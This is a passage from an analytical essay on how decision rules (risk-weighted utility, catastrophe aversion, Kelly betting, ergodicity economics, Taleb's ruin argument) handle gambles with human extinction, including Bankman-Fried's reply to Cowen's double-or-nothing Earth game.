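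The limit never reaches zero because the yearly risk also ends in extinction, so her caution also lowers the value of living with it. With r(x) = x¹⁰ and d = 0.1%, the future under the yearly risk falls in value from 500 years to 91, while a safe future is still worth 1,000. Even with this extreme caution, which values a 50% chance of a prize at a thousandth of the prize, she should accept a 21% chance of immediate extinction to end the yearly risk. With r(x) = x¹⁰⁰, the limit is still 4.5%. If the discount rate falls towards zero while the risk function stays the same, the limit rises towards 100%, as it does under expected value, but more slowly.

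Under REU, the reason distant years count for less also matters. A remaining danger no longer has the same effect as a discount rate of the same size, because the chooser weights the danger too. If distant years count for less only because a danger of m a year would remain after the gamble, she accepts when (1 − p)ᵏ > m/(m + h). With m and h both at 0.1% and r(x) = x¹⁰, the limit on p is 6.7%, compared with 21% for a discount rate of 0.1%. A future that still carries some danger is worth less to a cautious person, so she should risk less to get it.

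For power functions these limits are the same whether she judges the future as a whole or year by year. With the premium on certainty they differ. At d = 0.1%, a resolute chooser with the 0.95 rule accepts one-shot risks up to 50%, the same limit as an expected-value maximiser, because both options are uncertain and the penalty cancels out. If she works backwards year by year, the future under the yearly risk is worth only about 19 years to her, and she accepts one-shot risks up to 98% (own arithmetic). In that case, the premium on certainty makes her far more willing to risk extinction in one go than someone who is neutral about risk.

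### From 1% to zero and from 51% to 50%

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson points out in *Catastrophic Risk* that, under expected utility, cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to zero is exactly as valuable as cutting it from 51% to 50%, since either cut raises expected utility by 0.01 times the harm avoided. He doubts that this is right for catastrophes. A puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser raises a similar doubt. Most people say that if they were forced to play Russian roulette, they would pay more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to remove one of four.

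Expected utility recommends the reverse if the players care about money only while alive, because someone with four bullets in the gun will probably not live to miss what he paid. The same holds for a society that makes a sacrifice only if it survives. To cut a risk from 1% to zero, it should give up at most 1% of the value of its future. To cut the risk from 51% to 50%, it should give up as much as 2%, because there is only an even chance that it will survive to make the sacrifice (own arithmetic).

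Risk weighting alone does not support the intuition about the last bullet. With r(x) = x², if only the survivors bear the loss, the society should give up at most 2% of its future to cut the risk from 1% to zero and at most 4% to cut it from 51% to 50%. It should give up less for the first cut even though that cut raises its score more, by 0.020 against 0.010. The 0.95 rule reverses the order, to 6% for the first cut and 2% for the second. Explaining the intuition, like explaining Allais's paradox, therefore requires a function that falls steeply just below certainty.

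People with such a function have trouble sticking to their plans. Suppose a society with the 0.95 rule faces an unavoidable 50% risk of extinction. If it survives, it faces another risk of 1%, which it can remove by giving up 4% of its future. Before the first risk, it judges by final probabilities and plans to accept the second, because a 49.5% chance of the whole future is better than a 50% chance of 96% of it. Once it has survived the first risk, removing the second is worth a certain 0.96 and accepting it is worth 0.94, so the society removes it. If it foresaw this change, it would give up 3% of its future in advance to stop itself from giving up 4% later (own arithmetic).

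Epper and Fehr-Duda describe the same problem for any rank-dependent chooser who looks only at final probabilities and does not foresee her own change of mind. She becomes more risk-averse about a gamble as its date approaches. With Prelec's function, a 90% chance of surviving the gamble counts as 0.87 if 105 years of the yearly risk come first, and as 0.72 when the day arrives (own arithmetic). A society could therefore keep scheduling the gamble and cancelling it, while still living with the yearly risk.

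Epper and Fehr-Duda note that working backwards from the last stage removes these reversals. But this method also greatly changes values, as in the drop from 0.86 to 0.004. A resolute chooser avoids both problems, but her premium on certainty does not affect the standard choice, because neither option offers certainty.

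## A hundred deaths in one accident or in a hundred accidents

Risk weighting changes how much a probability counts. Catastrophe aversion, the preference for many small losses over one large one, concerns the loss itself. In 2000, a fire on a mountain railway at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people. The country mourned for two days, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares it with the 552 deaths on Austria's roads in 2010, which few people would call a catastrophe and which continued a welcome decline. (He dates the fire to 2010 as well, but it happened ten years earlier.)

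### Keeney's definition

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, made the idea precise by comparing risks that have a probability p of killing k people and otherwise kill nobody. The risk (p, k) is more catastrophic than the risk (p′, k′) if the expected number of deaths is the same (pk = p′k′) but k is larger than k′, so the event is rarer and kills more people. For example, a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies is more catastrophic than the certain death of 1% of the population, though the expected toll is about 80 million either way.

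Rheinberger and Treich (2016) extend the definition in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* to any two distributions of deaths with the same average, and call the more spread-out one more catastrophic. Their version can also be used to compare independent deaths with deaths that happen together. The table shows three risks, each with one expected death in a group of 100 people (own arithmetic).

| Risk to 100 people | Chance that nobody dies | Chance of two or more deaths | Expected cost if cost is deaths squared | Expected cost if cost is the square root of deaths |
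|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown person is certain to die | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Each person has an independent 1% risk | 37% | 26% | 1.99 | 0.77 |
| There is a 1% chance that all die together | 99% | 1% | 100 | 0.10 |

Every individual faces the same 1% risk in all three rows. Only the way the deaths go together differs.

The two cost columns use a social cost function of the form dᵞ, where d is the number of deaths. If γ is above 1, the cost rises faster than the number of deaths and society is catastrophe-averse. With γ = 2, a 1% chance that all 100 die is a hundred times worse than one certain death. If γ is below 1, each further death adds less to the cost than the one before, and society prefers the 1% chance that all die to one certain death, which Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance. If γ is 1, only the expected number of deaths matters. Standard cost-benefit analysis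 is also neutral, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum per life.

Both attitudes can be reasonable. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, and the government can carry on if it loses one of them. If each plane has a one-in-100,000 chance of crashing, flying separately almost doubles the chance of losing at least one leader, but it cuts the chance of losing both to one in ten billion (own arithmetic). Rheinberger and Treich contrast this with a case by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must choose among four planes and knows that one is defective, but not which. Schelling thought they should fly together, which gives them a 25% chance of all dying. If they took different planes, one would certainly die and the other three would have to live with the loss.

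### The day, the year and the century

A social cost function has to be applied to the deaths in some unit, such as a day or a year, and the choice of unit can determine the answer. Stefánsson imagines that exactly one person dies on the roads every day, while the railways have a daily 1 in 155 chance of an accident that kills 155. With γ = 2, the railways are 155 times as bad as the roads if society judges each day separately. They are only 42% worse if it judges the total for a year, because the road deaths also add up and an average year has more than two train accidents. Over a century, they are 0.4% worse (own arithmetic).

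Catastrophe aversion therefore fades when losses recur and add up, much as the caution of Samuelson's colleague did. It can't fade this way when the loss is extinction, because no later outcomes can average it out.

### Fair shares of risk

Stefánsson describes a remote village whose only two doctors, Ann and Bob, would be hard to replace. Each of the following options has one expected death.

| Option | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die |
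|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides which doctor dies | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides whether both die or neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ann dies | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Someone who wants people to end up equal may prefer a risk that kills both doctors or neither over a coin toss that kills exactly one. Someone who wants people to have equal chances may prefer independent risks for the two doctors over certain death for Ann. In both cases, the preferred option could kill both doctors, which is the catastrophe for the village.

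Keeney proved that equal chances and catastrophe aversion conflict in general. Let u(d) be the utility of d deaths. Preferring the independent risks to one certain death means that

¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to u(0) − u(1) > u(1) − u(2). The second death must matter less than the first, whereas a catastrophe-averse person thinks it matters more.

Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, which limits its relevance to real catastrophes. The assumption matters because dependent risks can be equal without any chance of losing both doctors. When a coin toss picks one victim, each doctor has the same chance of dying, but one survives exactly when the other dies.

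The conflict with equal outcomes remains. Rheinberger and Treich note that outcomes are most equal when everybody dies or nobody does. A planner who cared about this kind of equality would have a reason to prefer a 1% chance of human extinction to the certain death of 1% of people. That seems a good reason not to extend the preference from a family on a plane to all of humanity.

### What people choose

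Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

Wording has a large effect on these choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When they described the options by the number of deaths, 78% chose a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths over 400 certain deaths. When they described the same options by the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. James Druckman later gave both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain option.

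Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Of these, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents worse than the same number in one accident, and only 20% thought the single accident worse. In a Swedish study, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while about 40% of public administrators took each side.

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982), which used the first two risks in the table for 100 people. Of its 118 participants, 100 approved of sacrificing one person to spare everyone an independent 1% risk. But when Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. Neither study is much evidence about catastrophes, since the independent risks have only about a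 0.3% chance of killing five or more people (own arithmetic).

Keller and Sarin also asked how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal shares would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving it all to 50 islanders would leave those 50 with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal shares, which is the more catastrophic option by Rheinberger and Treich's definition. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal shares and 2.96 with unequal shares (own arithmetic), so a preference for larger catastrophes can hardly explain the choice. The participants chose equal shares because they were fairer, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

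Rheinberger's own experiment on road accidents gives better evidence, because it varied the frequency and the size of accidents separately. He estimated γ at 0.84, which makes one accident with 155 deaths as bad as about 69 accidents with one death each (own arithmetic). His participants said they would hold the planner accountable for many small accidents but saw rare large ones as random. Another explanation is that people cannot feel the difference between large numbers of deaths, so each additional death moves them less.

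The studies that did find aversion include one on nuclear accidents and one that questioned 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking of their own duties. All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. If people respond less and less to larger numbers, their answers may reflect a limit of human feeling, which would make them a poor guide to how much a society should do to prevent its own extinction.

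### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome whose utility falls below some threshold. On this definition, whether 155 road deaths are a catastrophe depends on whether they count as one outcome. Stefánsson suggests they might count as one if they all resulted from a decision to raise the speed limit.

Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, lists conditions that a catastrophe-averse decision rule should meet and proves that they are inconsistent. He concludes that we should give up "rigid" aversion, such as the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. He also considers a less rigid form. Stefánsson adds that the principles this aversion violates are strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, so someone who rejects expected utility may still face the conflict.

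Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out a related theorem that Peterson published in 2006. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold:

- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible, the safer act is better.
- **Dominance:** an act is never worse than another if it does at least as well whatever happens.
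- **Total order:** the chooser can rank all acts consistently.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if the ordinary outcomes of an act get worse, some cut in its chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for this.

In a simplified version of the problem, a pesticide has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise gives excellent harvests. By the Archimedean condition, some plan with slightly worse harvests and a lower chance of catastrophe, say 2%, is exactly as good. By the same reasoning, a third plan with still worse harvests and a 1% chance is exactly as good as the second. Because the ranking is transitive, the 1% plan is exactly as good as the 3% plan. But if a gap of two percentage points is enough to trigger precaution, the 1% plan must be strictly better.

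Boyer-Kassem gives three replies. First, Peterson's conditions require the chooser to know every possible outcome, but many advocates of precaution are concerned with dangers that nobody had listed, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer. Second, he rejects the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem, because he thinks precaution treats a catastrophe as a different kind of loss that no ordinary benefit can offset. Third, he argues that Peterson's wording does not capture the precautionary principle because it compares only the most likely catastrophe of each act. By that test, an act with a 2% chance of one catastrophe is worse than an act with ten independent 1% chances of catastrophe, although the second act is almost five times as likely to cause at least one (own arithmetic).

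Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes the theorem as a conflict between precaution and other "putative" norms of rational choice, so a believer in precaution may give up one of those norms instead. But a society that gave up the Archimedean condition could not take any extra risk of catastrophe above the negligible level, however large the benefit. Stefánsson observes that people accept small risks of death for modest gains, for example by crossing a road to pick up a dropped $10 note. Advocates of precaution can answer that one pedestrian's death is not a catastrophe for society.

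The theorem does not apply to Keeney's kind of aversion, because averaging dᵞ over the possible outcomes is expected utility with a curved loss function. A threshold also does little to settle the standard choice, because early and late extinction both fall below it.

### When the large loss is extinction

Keeney's definition compares risks with the same expected number of deaths, but a count of deaths leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive now, that 800 billion more will live after them if humanity survives, and that humanity would recover fully from losing 80 million people. A 1% chance of extinction then has the same expected number of deaths as the certain loss of 80 million people. Counting the lives that would never begin, its expected loss is 8.08 billion lives, or 101 times as many (own arithmetic).

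Someone who counts future people equally should therefore prefer the certain loss even if she has no catastrophe aversion. To find out whether she is also catastrophe-averse, we would have to offer her a one-in-10,100 chance of extinction instead of a 1% chance.

Rheinberger and Treich report an estimate by the judge Richard Posner that leaves out these later generations. Posner valued preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of the 12 billion people he expected to be alive. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but critics still find the total much too small.

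The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber extended catastrophe aversion to the timing of extinction. Their function, as Rheinberger and Treich give it, is the expected value of

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)(1 − εu₃)…],

where each u is the utility of one person or, in this application, one generation. Society is catastrophe-averse if ε is positive. If we treat each year as a generation, with a utility of 1 if humanity is alive and 0 if it is extinct, then T years of survival are worth

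1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … + (1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹.

Each additional year adds slightly less than the one before. The formula still treats all generations equally, since swapping the utilities of two years doesn't change the result.

Even so, a planner who uses it will discount the future if the date of extinction is uncertain. A benefit in year 1 improves every possible future, including the short ones, which are the worst, while a benefit in year 500 improves only futures that last at least that long, which are already good. With a constant hazard rate h, the weight of a small benefit falls by about h + ε a year. As h shrinks towards zero, the discount rate approaches ε, so even a tiny risk of extinction can justify substantial discounting (own arithmetic).

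In the standard choice, ε then takes the place of the discount rate d, and the planner accepts a one-shot risk p if it is below h/(h + ε). If the yearly risk h is 0.1% and ε is 1%, her limit is about 9%. Without any discounting or aversion, it would be close to 100%. This kind of catastrophe aversion therefore gives her a reason to refuse large gambles without treating later people as less important.

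It also has an unwelcome consequence, because no future can be worth more than 1/ε. At ε = 1% the maximum is 100. A century of survival followed by certain extinction is worth 63, while a 40% risk of immediate extinction, with a safe and endless future otherwise, is worth only 60 (own arithmetic). The planner is so averse to losing all generations together that she would choose certain extinction after a century.

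Market behaviour may not reveal whether a society has this attitude. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2013) compares a model of this multiplicative kind with ordinary discounting, in an economy where pollution can cause a collapse. Without the pollution problem, both models can fit the same economy at the same interest rate. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean et al.) reports that Bommier and others found in 2015 that the choice of model greatly affects how much pollution a society should prevent once collapse is possible. A society therefore cannot work out from an interest rate alone how much to spend on preventing extinction.

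## Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet on the Earth

Catastrophe aversion gives a planner a reason to refuse large gambles with everyone's future. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes, saw no such reason. In an interview recorded ten months before FTX went bankrupt, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a Benthamite, who wants the greatest total happiness, should be neutral about risks to social welfare (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

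Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, because if people from the first would have settled the second anyway, the copy adds less than it seems to. With that set aside, he was willing to take the hypothetical as given. He never explicitly said that he would play, but Cowen assumed he would and asked whether the St. Petersburg paradox would lead him into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

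In the St. Petersburg paradox, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The game pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play.

### Ten rounds and no last one

Each round of Cowen's game multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number of Earths is 22% higher, but the chance that any are left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. If 840 separate Earths each played ten rounds, on average one would survive and become 1,024 Earths, which accounts for the entire 22% gain over the original 840 (own arithmetic).

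Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because the chance of an enormously valuable existence outweighs the risk of ruin when the outcomes are averaged. Stopping after n rounds has an expected value of 1.02ⁿ Earths, so stopping one round later is always better. But never stopping is worth nothing, because it is certain to end in ruin. An expected-value maximiser therefore has no best plan, and if he accepts each round because it is favourable, he never stops, which is the worst plan.

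Very little risk aversion is enough to refuse the bet at 51%. A chooser who values n Earths at n raised to the power 0.97 refuses, since 0.51 × 2⁰·⁹⁷ is just under 1. Someone who follows risk-weighted expected utility with r(x) = x² plays only if the chance of winning is above 71%. But if Cowen offers a 90% chance of doubling, a chooser who values n Earths at √n accepts, because 0.9 × 1.41 is well above 1. She accepts again after every win, and she too ends with nothing if she never stops (own arithmetic). A curved utility function changes the odds at which the problem appears, but removing the problem for every such series of offers requires a ceiling on the value of Earths. Even with a ceiling, a chooser may accept many bets. If extra Earths stopped adding value beyond 1,024, an expected-value maximiser offered the 51% game would still plan to play ten rounds.

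### The Kelly rule

Gamblers have their own answer to favourable bets that can wipe them out, which is to bet less. John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, worked out how much less in 1956. Suppose a player stakes the same share w of his wealth on every toss of a coin that wins with probability p and pays even money. Every win multiplies his wealth by 1 + w and every loss by 1 − w. As *Portfolio Optimization for Binary Options Based on Relative Entropy* sets out, S wins and F losses therefore turn a starting sum P₀ into

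P₀(1 + w)ˢ(1 − w)ᶠ.

Over many tosses the share of wins settles near p, so the logarithm of his wealth grows per toss by

G = p ln(1 + w) + (1 − p) ln(1 − w).

G is highest where its slope is zero, which is where p/(1 + w) = (1 − p)/(1 − w). Solving for w gives w = 2p − 1, the formula that *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* quotes for a double-or-nothing coin. At p = 51%, the Kelly stake is 2% of wealth. The table compares the growth of the average with the growth a single player can count on in the long run (own arithmetic).

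| Share staked at 51% | Growth of expected wealth per toss | Long-run growth of one player's wealth per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.015% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 0.08% | about 0 |
| 10% | 0.2% | −0.3% |
| 50% | 1% | −12% |
| 100% | 2% | total loss |

The middle column keeps rising with the stake, so an expected-value maximiser stakes everything. The last column turns negative at stakes above about 4%, so most possible stakes are ruinous even though the coin is favourable.

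Maximising G is the same as maximising expected log wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A Kelly bettor will therefore never stake everything, however large the prize, unless he is certain to win. If his chance of winning a double-or-nothing bet is 99.9999%, he stakes 99.9998% of his wealth.

Betting by the Kelly rule is still risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes a simulation of a thousand investors who each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. With full Kelly stakes, 166 investors ended with more than $100,000, but 84 lost at least half their money, and the unluckiest had $18 left. With half the Kelly stake, one investor passed $100,000 and ten lost half. Ziemba's point that a Kelly bettor cannot go bankrupt depends on the bettor not borrowing and on wealth being infinitely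 divisible.

The second condition fails in Cowen's game. Under the Kelly criterion, someone offered an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning should stake 2% of their wealth, but Cowen's game only allows staking the whole Earth. A Kelly bettor would therefore refuse to play, even if the chance of winning were 99.9999%.

### The average over players and one player over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the problem is more fundamental than the size of the stake. His *The infamous coin toss* describes a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. If a large number of players start with $100 each, after one toss half of them have $150 and half have $60. The average is $105, and it keeps growing by 5% a round.

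A player who starts with $100 has $150 after heads and $90 if tails comes next. She loses 10% over one head and one tail, or about 5% per toss. In the long run she will get about as many heads as tails, so her wealth shrinks towards zero while the crowd's average grows.

After a hundred tosses the average holding is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads has 52 cents, and only about 14% of players are ahead (own arithmetic). The game is not ergodic, meaning that one player's average over time differs from the average over many players. In Samuelson's game, where the dollar stakes are the same on every toss, a player's average gain per toss does approach the expected $50, if he can keep playing through losses.

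Peters concludes that expected value is the answer to a question that the individual never faces. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), an earlier paper in this line of work, makes the provocative claim that the average over players assumes an infinite number of parallel universes. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann propose that people maximise the growth of their wealth over time, which in many cases makes a utility function unnecessary. This means maximising expected log wealth when wealth compounds, as Kelly did, and expected dollars when stakes are fixed in dollars.

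Cowen's game is far from ergodic. The average value over many Earths grows 2% a round, but any single Earth that keeps playing is eventually destroyed, after about two rounds on average. It takes about 840 Earths to produce one that survives ten rounds, and these are the parallel universes that Peters objects to averaging over.

Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, applies the coin toss to population. A wizard offers a planet of a million people either a constant population for ever or a coin toss every generation that makes the next generation 50% larger or 40% smaller. After 300 generations, the expected population under the coin toss is over two trillion, but the typical population is below one person. Harwood uses the geometric average, which raises each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Under this average, the constant population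 is the better choice.

Harwood's further claim that maximising long-run growth carries a lower risk of extinction than any other strategy is wrong as stated. Ziemba's half-Kelly investors grew their money more slowly but were much less likely to lose half of it, and someone who never bets cannot lose anything. Betting less improves both growth and safety only for people who are betting more than the growth-maximising amount.

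### The economists' replies

Samuelson was the best-known critic of Kelly betting long before Peters took up the subject. He accepted that a player who maximises expected log wealth will, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of bets grows, end up ahead of anyone who bets by a substantially different rule. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he granted that the log player would almost surely beat him over enough plays, but he denied that this was a reason to change how he bet. According to Ross, Samuelson argues in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) that this kind of convergence is too weak to show that other choices are irrational.

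In Peters's coin toss, a player who starts with $100 and stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, the Kelly stake for that coin, will have about $186 if 50 of a hundred tosses come up heads. A player who stakes everything each time will have 52 cents after the same tosses. But the second player's expected wealth is $13,150 and the first's is $346 (own arithmetic). Neither has made a mistake about probabilities. The second cares enough about the rare enormous win to accept being poorer almost every time. Calling that irrational requires a premise about what she should care about. Ziemba concedes most of Samuelson's points and defends the Kelly rule as a good tool for people who do want long-run growth.

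Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied to Peters in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, published in *Nature Physics*, where he had made his case a year earlier. They write that expected utility ranks probability distributions and can apply to a choice that one person makes only once. It does not require ergodicity or an average over time or people, because any decision under risk involves imagining outcomes that will never occur.

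They also give an example in which maximizing the growth rate is a terrible choice. Someone with $10,000 must go through three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, so it always leaves less than a cent. Process B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of multiplying wealth by 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively ruin, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because it loses three powers of ten per round while B loses an average of about nineteen.

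Peters's side can reply that B's first disaster arrives after 10,000 rounds on average and wipes out far more than the gains from the previous 10,000 rounds (own arithmetic). The growth rate is a good guide for a player who must play a million rounds, but a bad one for a player who plays three. *Menger 1934 revisited* grants that time averages mean something in practice only if the system has time to run through the relevant range of outcomes. I read this as a large concession for any argument about a gamble taken once.

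A further reply is that the coin toss refutes only a linear utility function. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes a news report which says that people in expected utility theory try to maximise their wealth. That follows from maximising expected value, not expected utility. A person with log utility refuses Peters's toss, since the average of ln 1.5 and ln 0.6 is negative. Peters's 2011 paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, calls his solution mathematically equivalent to the log utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century.

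Peters and Adamou answer this in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) by letting utility itself compound. Expected utility then rises 5% a round, while any one gambler's utility falls about 5%. An economist will say that utility by definition already measures how good each outcome is, so anyone who really has those utilities should play.

None of this gives Bankman-Fried a reason to decline the coin toss, because his utility was linear in Earths, if not in dollars. It does not refute him either. People readily accept that a billionaire gets less from $100 than a beggar does. Harwood asks whether saving a life is likewise worth less when ten billion other people are alive than when nine billion are, and the answer is far from obviously yes. Someone who thinks every life counts the same has a reason for linear utility that a gambler playing for money lacks, and the ergodicity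 argument doesn't address that reason.

Peters's theory has some support as a description of behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021), participants chose roughly as if they had linear utility when wins and losses were fixed sums and log utility when they were percentages. Doctor and colleagues, who saw an early version, object that only ten of each treatment's 312 rounds counted for payment and that the experimenters kept the final sums between zero and about $560. Wealth therefore did not compound without limit. The percentage gambles were also harder to judge, which by itself makes people cautious.

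Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, is much harsher. In his example, an investor divides money between a safe and a risky asset. Maximising the growth rate leads to the same split for everyone, while maximising expected utility leads to that split only for people with log utility. Under expected utility, someone twice as risk-averse as they are should hold half as much of the risky asset. Toda mainly objects that ergodicity economics makes no testable predictions, which seems inconsistent with his granting that it makes one in this example.

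More recent papers use the coin toss less polemically. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) treats the mathematics of log maximisation as uncontroversial and says the old dispute was over the claim that every investor should bet that way. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes software agents that learned by trial and error how much to stake on a version of Peters's toss. They came to stake less than everything, but still so much that they ended with less than they started with. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats the example and warns that it does not generalise to real complex systems. That warning seems right to me for extinction, since nobody knows the odds and they may change from round to round.

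### Ruin as an infinite cost

Taleb, like Peters, starts from the difference between many people gambling once and one person gambling repeatedly. The Currency's *To reach your investing potential, do these four things* quotes the opening of his essay "The Logic of Risk-Taking", in which a hundred people each gamble a set amount at a casino and someone works out the edge by counting the money they have left. Someone who goes to the casino a hundred days in a row can't use that figure, because if he goes bust he misses the remaining days.

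Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is infinitely bad depends on measuring harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. They also assume that the possible gains are finite when they dismiss cost-benefit analysis. They apply their precautionary principle only to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread everywhere, which in their view includes genetically modified crops but largely excludes nuclear power.

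The weak step is the assumption that the gains are finite. If a loss is infinite because it lasts for ever, then ending a danger that would otherwise have destroyed everything is an infinite gain for the same reason. In the standard choice, the one-shot risk is taken to end such a danger, so the possible gain and the possible loss are both infinite.

Their treatment of nature has a similar problem. To avoid forbidding everything, they set some risks at practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. But Ord's figure for natural risk, one in a million a year, is above zero, and one millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite. They therefore need a cut-off below which risks do not count, but their own argument that small risks accumulate counts against such a cut-off.

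They warn that taking one small risk of ruin leads to taking another, which implies that such a risk is rarely one-off. Whether that is true depends on what the risk was taken to achieve.

The argument applies to Cowen's game because a player who wins is offered the same bet at the same odds, so whatever reason he had to take the first bet is also a reason to take the next. In the standard choice, however, the reason to gamble is to end the yearly risk. If the gamble succeeds, that risk is gone and a second gamble would achieve nothing.

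The repetition objection deserves more weight as a claim about character. A society that has persuaded itself to accept a 10% chance of extinction may well do so again. If each survival has a 50% chance of leading to another such gamble, the total risk is 18%. If the chance is 90%, the total is 53% (own arithmetic). Someone weighing the standard choice should count these later gambles as a consequence of the first and compare the total, rather than the 10%, with the yearly risk. That makes the gamble less attractive without ruling it out. Repetition is also first of all an objection to the yearly risk, because a danger that returns every year is the clearest case of taking the same chance of ruin over and over.

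### The log rule in the standard choice

Bankman-Fried could safely decline Cowen's bet. The standard choice about catastrophic risk has no safe option, and the risk-averse rules that firmly rule out Cowen's bet give little guidance on it.

Suppose first that only the state of the world at some later date matters, and that extinction has a value of zero. Both options carry some chance of extinction by then, so both have an expected log value of minus infinity. Harwood makes the same point with geometric averages, which are zero whenever extinction is possible. A 1% risk of extinction therefore ties with a 99% risk, as it does under Taleb's infinite cost.

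Counting the years of survival breaks the tie, but nobody should trust the answer from maximising expected log years, because it depends almost entirely on how quickly everyone would die. Under a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity lasts a thousand years on average, and the expected logarithm of its remaining years is 6.33. If a successful gamble brings exactly 10,000 safe years, someone who maximises expected log years accepts a risk of up to 31% when "immediate" extinction takes a year, 19% when it takes a day and 11% when it takes a second. When it takes no time at all, she refuses every gamble (own arithmetic). An expected-value maximiser accepts a risk of up to about 90% in all four cases.

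The long-run growth rate does not help either. It describes what happens to someone who repeats a gamble many times, and the one-shot risk happens once. The yearly risk repeats, but without growth. Each year humanity either continues or ends, so over an unlimited run the time average reflects only that humanity ends.

Harwood breaks the tie by giving extinction a tiny positive value, comparing the two geometric averages and letting that value shrink to zero. The option with the lower chance of extinction then always wins, whatever else the options offer. In Harwood's own example, the rule even prefers a certain loss of 99.9% of the population to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of extinction combined with an arbitrarily large population. The rule also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility, which requires some chance of the worst outcome to be small enough to accept.

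When no option is safe, the Kelly, Peters and Taleb arguments still support a usable rule, which is to add up each option's risk over the whole period and choose the option with the lower total. Under this rule, one would decline the bet in Cowen's game. Someone who cares only about survival at a fixed date would follow the same rule, so its recommendations also depend on the date. The longer the yearly risk would last, the larger the one-shot risk the rule permits.

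## Choosing when the yearly risk itself is unknown

To choose the option with the lower total risk, a society needs a figure for each risk, but nobody has measured either. Experts estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but Stefánsson doubts that anyone should base decisions on numbers that the experts would call guesses. Many people avoid options whose probabilities they don't know, even when they have no reason to think those options are worse. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion.

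### Two urns

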